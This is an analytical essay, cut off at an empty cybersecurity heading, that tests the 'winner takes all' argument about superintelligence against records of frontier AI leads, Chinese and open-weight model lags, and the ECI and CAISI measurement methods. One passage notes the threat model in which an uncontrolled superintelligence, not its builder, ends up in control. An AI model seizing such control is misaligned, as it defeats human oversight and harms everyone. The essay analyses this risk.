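# How long leads in AI last, and whether the first to superintelligence would take all

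## The argument that the first to superintelligence takes everything

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies in the United States and China openly aim to build it. Most forecasts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could do most of the tasks humans now do, to arrive somewhat earlier. Some company executives and government advisers argue that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain lasting control over the long-term future, and that this justifies heavy spending and great risk to be first.

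Any such argument concerns leads at the frontier, which is the highest capability any AI system has shown at a given date. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and the others are followers. A developer's position depends in large part on training compute, the amount of calculation it uses to train a model, which grows with the number and quality of its chips and the time they run. Training produces the model's parameters, or "weights", which are a very large set of numbers. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and adapt, so a rival can have the same capability on the day the model is released.

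### Five premises

The case for racing looks straightforward, but Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that it conceals several premises that deserve separate treatment. Written out in full, it needs five:

1. One actor, a company or a state, reaches the threshold before anyone else.
2. Its lead over the next actor then lasts, or grows.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
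4. The holder turns that advantage into permanent control.
5. The future at stake is so vast that even a small gain in the chance of winning outweighs large risks.

The first four make up the winner-takes-all assumption, and the fifth turns it into advice to race. Proponents disagree about whether the threshold is superintelligence or the earlier point where AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.

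The fifth premise introduces the word "lightcone". In physics, the future light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from it could ever reach, given that nothing travels faster than light. In this debate, the word means the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and, by extension, all the value anyone could create there. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once said that a company that built AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the line in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, along with Altman's view that no single group of investors should have that value.

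An astronomically large prize can outweigh ordinary costs of racing, such as money, but its size does not help justify a greater risk of destroying the prize itself. Suppose the future is worth V if one's own side wins, some fraction v of that if a rival wins, and nothing if the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone. With a chance q of catastrophe, and a chance p of winning if there is none, the expected value is (1 − q) × (p + (1 − p)v) × V. Since V multiplies the whole expression, it does not affect whether racing is better than holding back. Say that racing raises p from 50% to 60%. If a rival's victory is worth nothing, racing is better as long as it cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe by less than a sixth, for instance from 90% to anything above 75%. If a rival's victory is worth half as much as one's own, the largest acceptable cut is about 6% of the original chance, and if it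 is worth nine tenths as much, about 1%. The fifth premise therefore depends on racers placing a low value on a rival's victory, rather than on the size of the prize.

### Who claims which premise

The argument's terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A "singleton" is a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's chapter summary for a reading group, presents Bostrom's view that a project gains the decisive advantage if a big enough gap opens between it and the rest. On this view, the gap will be larger if the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast. The size of the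 gap also depends on how quickly ideas diffuse, whether governments regulate or expropriate the winner, and how easily a project that is far enough ahead can stay ahead.

Bostrom's argument does not require a long lead. In his historical examples, the front-runner was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, and he thinks such a margin could be enough even if the second project starts its own takeoff before the first has finished. The faster capability grows, the larger the gap that a given lead produces. If two projects follow the same path three months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, roughly 8,000 times. Bostrom treats whether the front-runner would then form a singleton as a separate question, and he considers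 a superintelligence more likely to do so than a human group. He therefore links the first four premises conditionally.

Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, recast the matter as one of national security. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage of the US-led coalition over Iraq in 1991. That coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying over 3,000. He puts its technological edge at 20 to 30 years, so the comparison depends on how much superintelligence would speed up military progress. He argues that it would compress a century of military advances into less than a decade. If each year of lead were worth ten years of ordinary progress, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's edge. A lead of three months would be worth only two and a half years,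 far less than the coalition had.

Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks it "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He gives a different reason, which is that months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might win before anyone had deployed them widely, for example by shutting down an opponent's forces through hacking. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, and he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could remove nearly every historical threat to his rule. He therefore holds strong versions of premises 3 and 4.

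He is rather pessimistic, however, about how long the lead will last. Unless American laboratories tighten their security, he expects China to steal the key algorithms or the weights themselves and match US capabilities. He also doesn't think that winning justifies every risk. He wants a long lead partly to allow time for safety work, such as a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which he thinks would be possible with a lead of two years but not with one of two months.

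*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of this kind under the name "dominance doctrine". In one of them, a pitch deck reported by the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This version of premise 2 is unusually testable because it gives dates. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

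Anthropic's later position is more guarded. *2028* (2026), its policy paper on competition with China, argues that an advantage in compute compounds into better algorithms and then into a "durable lead", and that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. But the paper rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and expects an ongoing contest.

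A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, comes closer to asserting all five premises. According to the commentary, the period for which the winner of the AGI race holds a monopoly is "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". States will therefore race even at a high risk of ruin, because they share the risk with everyone and would keep the prize to themselves. In the notation above, this sets v at zero or below. But the commentary is a warning about this trap, and it ends with a call to restructure the game. People who assert all five premises and recommend acting on them are hard to find.

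The dominance doctrine also assumes, as Amadori and colleagues observe, that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control, which none of the five premises states. Those who expect AI to cause human extinction largely agree with the doctrine about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, and reject only this assumption. If they are right, the winner in premise 4 is the AI system, and the country that built it loses along with everybody else.

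### Many comparable powers

The opposing view is that several AI developers, or several states, will stay close enough to keep each other in check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an early version of this argument in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a coalition, and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to beat the rest of the world.

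A commenter objected that a project could aim at a smaller target than the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments are more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the reverse. His number depends on the project's budget. A developer that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain to reach the same total, and AI budgets have grown much closer to that amount since 2014. Grace adds that AI as a whole could outproduce humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many parties run copies of it for their own purposes.

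Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, tries to rebut this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). As he paraphrases it, the view is that AI should resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another, and with coalitions to balance any front-runner. In the text that AI Impacts carries, he accepts that a few leading nations always kept one another in check during that era. But he thinks a project that has gone through an intelligence explosion could out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and that even a gradual takeoff could carry one project far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

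Beren (2026), a blogger on AI, calls the two pictures "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism", and proposes that the first requires a self-improving AI to double its capability in much less time than its nearest competitor needs to catch up. Training a successor model now commonly takes three to six months, so a leader six months ahead would complete one or two rounds of self-improvement before its rival began. If everyone then improves at the same rate, the leader stays six months ahead. The leader must also turn its intelligence into power within that window. A cyberattack on rival laboratories might be quick enough, but winning elections or cornering markets probably takes longer. If these conditions fail, a developer that arrives a few months late loses some market share and little else. Beren leans only weakly towards this outcome, because an AI that could learn new skills without retraining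 would improve itself much faster.

Mateusz disputes a different step in the argument, the one from superiority to control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and, after 2003, Iraq, but he thinks it failed to get the political outcome it wanted in any of them. Iraq also complicates Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War, because destroying the country's army turned out to be quite a different task from deciding its future. However, these examples concern a power that wanted to get its way by morally acceptable means, so they are less reassuring about one that would use any means.

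OpenAI has publicly shifted towards the view that many companies will build AGI. In May 2025 it moved to remove its cap on investors' profits. It said the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but does not suit a world with many AGI companies (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). OpenAI had a financial interest in removing the cap, so its explanation is weak evidence that there will be many such companies, but it is still a striking change from Altman's lightcone remark.

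### What a record of leads can test

A complete record of who led in AI, by how much and for how long, would settle only part of this dispute. It would bear directly on premise 2, the claim that the lead lasts or grows, and less directly on premise 3, because an actor has to turn its lead into a permanent advantage while it still leads. The claim that somebody will be first is nearly trivial, unless nobody reaches superintelligence or two actors reach it together. Whether an advantage can become permanent also depends on politics, military power and who controls the AI. How much risk the lightcone justifies depends on values and the odds of catastrophe.

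Leads in AI have mostly been short so far, which supports the sceptics. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, combines many tests into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

But all of these leads arose while humans did most AI research. Models helped more and more, but the mechanism proponents rely on, in which a leader's AI does its research and so widens its lead, was at most beginning to work. Anthropic expects this feedback effect to strengthen as models do more of the research. Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of AI race rhetoric, who also finds it plausible that a "phase change" will at some point let the leading actor keep its advantage indefinitely.

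Short leads now predict short leads later only if followers can keep catching up at a similar pace, through their own research, copying or theft, once AI systems do most of the work of developing AI. Automation might instead speed up the leader much more than everyone else, and we can't tell from past leads which will happen.

### Three measures of a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement over leads comes from mixing them up. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes three:

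- The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on a capability scale, in points.
- The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the level the follower has now reached.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today.

Suppose the leader is at 109 points on some scale, the follower is at 100, and the leader passed 100 six months ago. The capability gap is 9 points and the calendar lag is six months. Suppose also that the follower gains 1.5 points a month, just enough to keep pace, with only 0.3 coming from its own research. The other 1.2 comes from diffusion, meaning whatever it picks up from the leader.

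Suppose the leader now stops. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, here 1.2/9 or about 13%, so it adds fewer points as the follower approaches. The follower makes up about 6.2 points in the first six months and the last 2.8 in the next six, so catching up takes twice the calendar lag. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap, δ is the monthly share that diffusion closes, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. A follower that relied entirely on its own research, at 1.5 points a month, would catch up in six months.

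Gan's fuller version of the model, in which computing power keeps growing, also has the follower starting six months behind and taking twelve months to catch up. Both figures are targets taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Gan infers from them that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Catching up can also take less time than the lag. In the model, a follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

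Real models show the differences too. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), estimates a calendar lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It also estimates, from the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies, that a Chinese developer will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April 2026 release. The nine-month figure resembles a catch-up time, but it extrapolates from progress made while the leaders were still advancing. If much of that progress is diffusion, catching up would take longer if the frontier actually halted.

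## How long one company has stayed ahead

Tenure is the time a model or company holds the top score before another passes it. The capability gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time instead compare a leader with a follower. Measuring tenure over several years requires a scale that covers both GPT-4 and the models of 2026. No single test can cover that range, because leading models soon score close to 100% on tests that were hard a year or two earlier.

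### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI gets round this problem by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. In the method that Epoch AI describes, each model has one number, its ECI score C. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty D and a slope a, which expresses how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

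expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 160 about 88%. Models at 170 and 175 should score 98.2% and 99.3%, so this benchmark can hardly separate them and Epoch needs a harder one.

Epoch fits all these numbers at once to match the scores that models have achieved. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and intends a point to mean the same everywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds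 at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

The scores come from over 50 benchmarks. Epoch runs some itself and takes the rest from independent leaderboards and the developers. A model needs at least four results to get a score. Developers can choose which results to publish, and Epoch's own tests partly correct for this. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which is harder to correct for.

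Each score is quite uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the 90% confidence intervals of the record-setting models since o1 are about three to six points wide. GPT-4's is wider, from 121 to 130, because there are few results for early models. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data gave GPT-4 a range of 115 to 133. The scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds models or benchmarks, because it then re-estimates all the scores.

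### Tenure by model

In July 2026 Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI measured the days between the release of each record-setting model and the next. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest leads lasted 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for its o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

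GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared. In Epoch AI's September data it scores 126.2, about three points above the trend line for its era. The best score from any other company in 2023 was 121.1, by Anthropic's Claude Instant in August. The frontier was also moving slowly, at about 6 points a year. It has moved at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch's earlier estimate, which split the periods at April 2024 instead, was about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

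This change of pace accounts for part of the fall in tenure. In the September data, the median record-setter beat the previous one by about 2 points. The frontier now advances that far in seven weeks, but at the old pace it would have taken 17. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the short tenures as a sign of much fiercer competition, which is plausible, but one company with no rivals would also produce short tenures if it released steadily better models.

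### Tenure by company

Epoch's September table lists 17 models that succeeded GPT-4 at the top of the index up to June 2026. Eight of them were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model. The premise that a lead lasts or grows is about the developer, so consecutive records by the same company should count as one lead.

The table below joins them. Its figures are calculated from Epoch's release dates, because Epoch publishes only the count by model. The last two entries, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, use newer data. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, date Claude Fable 5.2's record to 9 November.

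| Company | Took the lead with | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
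| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | (ongoing in mid-November) |

The first ten spells cover 1,269 days, and OpenAI led for 1,014 of them (80%). The median spell lasted 85 days. Including the eleventh spell changes the median to 84 days and OpenAI's share to 81%. (Epoch's September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March, which would move six days from Google to OpenAI.) Turnover among models therefore overstates turnover among companies. OpenAI's six spells lasted a median of about six months, while no other company has completed a spell as long as three months.

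OpenAI usually led, but its lead did not grow. When it released o1 in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, cut that margin to 3 points in 34 days with its R1 model, and Anthropic cut it to less than 1 point within ten weeks. GPT-5 started with a margin of 3.1 points in August 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro started with a margin of 5.8 points in April 2026, which Anthropic erased in 47 days. If being ahead had helped OpenAI get further ahead, these margins should have grown and lasted longer.

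The 80% figure probably exaggerates OpenAI's advantage, too. The company made 13 of the 18 record-setting models up to June 2026, some of them only slightly better than the previous one. A company that releases every small improvement immediately spends more days in the lead than an equally capable one that saves its improvements for a yearly release.

Epoch AI notes that only three companies have ever led, all of them American. xAI came close in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored 146.9 against 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro. In mid-August 2026, xAI's best model was about 6 points behind the leader and Meta's about 7, which is five or six months of progress at the current pace. This record doesn't refute the prediction in Anthropic's pitch deck that a group of companies would leave everyone else behind, but it does count against the stronger idea that one member of the group was already leaving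 the others behind.

### How much depends on small differences

Many of the changes in the table are too small to be certain. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring 0.3 points higher, and its interval, 122 to 129, lies entirely inside GPT-4's. OpenAI's updated version, GPT-4 Turbo, would have taken the record from GPT-4 a month earlier if it had scored 0.3 points higher. In the September data, models broke the record 17 times, but only o1-mini and o1 had intervals entirely above the previous record holder's.

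Requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict test, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap somewhat. Lee counts any increase as a change of leader, and expects that counting only significant changes would lengthen several tenures moderately. Suppose instead that a company loses the lead only when a rival's whole interval lies above that of the leader's last model to set a clear record. OpenAI then leads for 980 days, from March 2023 until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Google leads for 107 days, until GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. After that OpenAI leads to the end of the September data. Even Google's lead depends on GPT-5 having no interval, because it is one of the two fixed points of the scale. The rule favours whoever already leads, so OpenAI's 980 days mean only that no rival was clearly ahead of it. For much of that time, OpenAI was not clearly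 ahead of all its rivals either.

The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, whose ranking against GPT-5.5 Pro differs between versions of the data. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which gave Anthropic its first lead in about two years. Fable 5 is 0.3 points behind in the July data used in Lee's study and 0.8 points ahead in the September data, though neither model had changed. On the July scores, the OpenAI lead that began in December 2025 would have lasted until at least the start of September, almost nine months instead of six.

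Epoch has since changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that directly estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report that, by this measure, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A count of leads that required, say, 90% confidence would treat the second pair as a tie. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, half the typical gain when a model sets a new record.

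Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the new version's results depend on how the modeller trims perfect scores to slightly below 100%. The trimming is needed because a logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability. The choice of how to trim should matter most at the top of the index, where perfect scores are most common.

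### Different leaders in different fields

A single score also averages over fields in which different companies lead. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch puts the scores for each field on the same scale as the overall score, so 170 in mathematics means Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall score of 170 would be expected to.

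Under the winner-takes-all assumption, a lead could grow because AI does the research that produces better AI. Skill at software engineering is more directly relevant to that research than skill at mathematics competitions or general knowledge. In September 2026 Anthropic led in software engineering, while the table above has OpenAI in the lead.

The companies rank differently on the Intelligence Index than on the ECI. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds the Intelligence Index from nine evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's new model took first place on it in the autumn with 59 points, one ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had therefore been ahead of OpenAI on this index before Google passed both, during a period when OpenAI led on the ECI. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on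 only four of the nine evaluations. It trailed Claude Opus 5.5 in programming, and models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot AI in knowledge work.

Google's result also shows that a company can fall behind and return. In Epoch's September data, its best model was more than 5 points behind the leader in mid-August, a gap equal to between four and five months of progress. The two indices are not interchangeable, so it is uncertain how much ground Google recovered, but the lag clearly did not stop Google from competing.

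### Models that companies hold back

All these dates are release dates, and a company can have a better model than the one it sells. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Google's 22 days in the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro fell between those dates. If the o3 that OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released, which is uncertain, then OpenAI had the best publicly known model for 432 days without a break, from September 2024 to November 2025.

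In April 2026 the distortion went the other way. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partner organisations had already been using it to do so. The public could not use the model, and Epoch lists it without a score. In the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and took its 5.8-point lead over Anthropic's best publicly available model. Anthropic may well have been level or ahead for part of the 180 days that the table credits to OpenAI, but the index can't show whether it was without a score for Mythos Preview.

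Epoch's data also include an unreleased and unscored Google system for mathematical research, and in October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it had not released. Specialised systems like these might score poorly on a general index even if Epoch could test them. General models now often reach the public late as well. Google, for example, gave the first access to Gemini 4 Carbon to organisations that defend against cyberattacks.

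Delays of this kind matter most when the leader holds its models back longer than a follower does, because the public record can then show a change of leader that never took place. A developer whose best model was speeding up its own research would have a strong reason to keep that model to itself, at least for a while. The index would not show a growing lead until the developer released a model.

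### Anthropic's lead in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point margin equals about four months of progress at the pace since late 2024, and no model after o1 in the September data beat the previous record by as much. Epoch's trend line from September was at about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the result is at the top of the expected range. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI's contributions to AI research are accelerating progress, but they stress that this is one data point.

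This time the second index also ranks Anthropic first. Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic's lead is therefore better supported than most of the leads in the table, which were smaller than the error bars.

Anthropic's fourth spell in the lead may already be over. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. He found it more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful, and he kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch's November figures predate Astra. If it scores above 174, Anthropic's lead will have lasted about four weeks at most.

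## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

The companies that have led the ECI are all American, and their closest foreign challengers are Chinese. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Epoch AI notes, whereas the best American models are closed. Chinese models and open-weight models therefore trail by similar amounts, and people often quote one lag as if it were the other. But Meta, Google and OpenAI have also published open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its stronger models closed.

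### Lags on the Epoch index

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the best American model was last at or below its level. It treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. American rivals had taken almost a year to beat GPT-4, so the maximum reflects GPT-4's unusual strength as well as the weakness of Chinese models.

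The newest models in that comparison came out in December 2025. By then, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released that April. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 2.2 points lower. Epoch later re-estimated the scores and the gap shrank to 0.8 points, which counts as a tie under the one-point rule. Re-estimating scores can therefore shift the estimated lag by a couple of months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 beat o3 outright in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

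Epoch AI found that open-weight models from all countries lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, up to October 2025. For January to May 2026, the figure was four months, or 8 points. These lags are shorter than the lag for Chinese models partly because of Meta. In July 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B came within half a point of it. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released that June, was about 3 points below GPT-4o.

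Epoch AI's lenient test for catching up also lowers its 2026 figure. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample from its benchmark results and recalculates every score. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

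### Why 8 points can mean four months

An eight-point gap seems to amount to more than four months. The frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The lenient test accounts for two of the three missing months. The third comes from the frontier moving in jumps, as one case from Epoch's data shows. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That 7.8-point gap equals 6.6 months of progress at the average pace. But the frontier passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the calendar lag was 5.1 months. The two figures differ because the frontier had barely moved for the three months before Gemini 3 Pro and then rose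 unusually fast.

Under the lenient test, the lag could be even shorter. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored only 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5% of the samples, but did not do so against the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on 5 February, its lag on 23 April would have been two and a half months.

Both of these lags are below the averages of six and four months because an open-weight model had just come out. A lag is smallest on the day the follower releases a model, and it then grows by a day each day until the follower's next improvement. When GPT-5.5 Pro appeared, the capability gap between Kimi K2.6 and the frontier immediately widened from 6.1 to 7.8 points, but the calendar lag didn't change that day. Reports that the gap is widening or narrowing often depend on which side released a model last.

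### Tests that developers have not seen

Epoch warns that its estimates of the gap may be too low. Leading American companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Private benchmarks offer a check on this because developers can't tune a model to tests they haven't seen.

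The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses two such tests. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model and the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. The theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and individual benchmark tasks as questions. A model's chance of success follows the same logistic curve as in the ECI, but CAISI fits the curve to each task instead of each benchmark and gives all tasks the same slope.

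CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28 points. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

The size of the difference varied greatly between benchmarks:

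| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
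| PortBench (unpublished) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |

In mathematics, the Chinese model beat Opus 4.6 and came within 3 points of GPT-5.5. But it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 or 34 points on the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench tests a model's ability to rewrite a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks are unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

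On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, whereas CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the disagreement.

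It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench, which suggests tuning, but Opus 4.6's deficit also grew, from 2 points to 18. The public test seems to have become much less able to distinguish between strong models, whoever built them, so tuning can account for only part of the growth in V4 Pro's deficit.

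The eight-month estimate also depends on how CAISI weights the results. Each of the five fields counts equally, and the benchmarks within a field share its weight. ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test are alone in their fields, so each gets a fifth of the total, while PortBench gets a tenth. Together, these three tests, where V4 Pro was furthest behind, get half the weight. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably have shortened the estimated lag, but it would also have given a third of the weight to three mathematics tests that are nearly useless for ranking these models.

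CAISI isn't neutral either. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, describes it as a key element of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI published its method and committed to a set of tests in advance, which makes it hard to dismiss the findings as biased.

Epoch and CAISI have also disagreed about progress within China. On the ECI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) beat DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) by 6.5 points, which is more than five months of frontier progress. CAISI agreed that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release but found it only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics.

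### Cybersecurity

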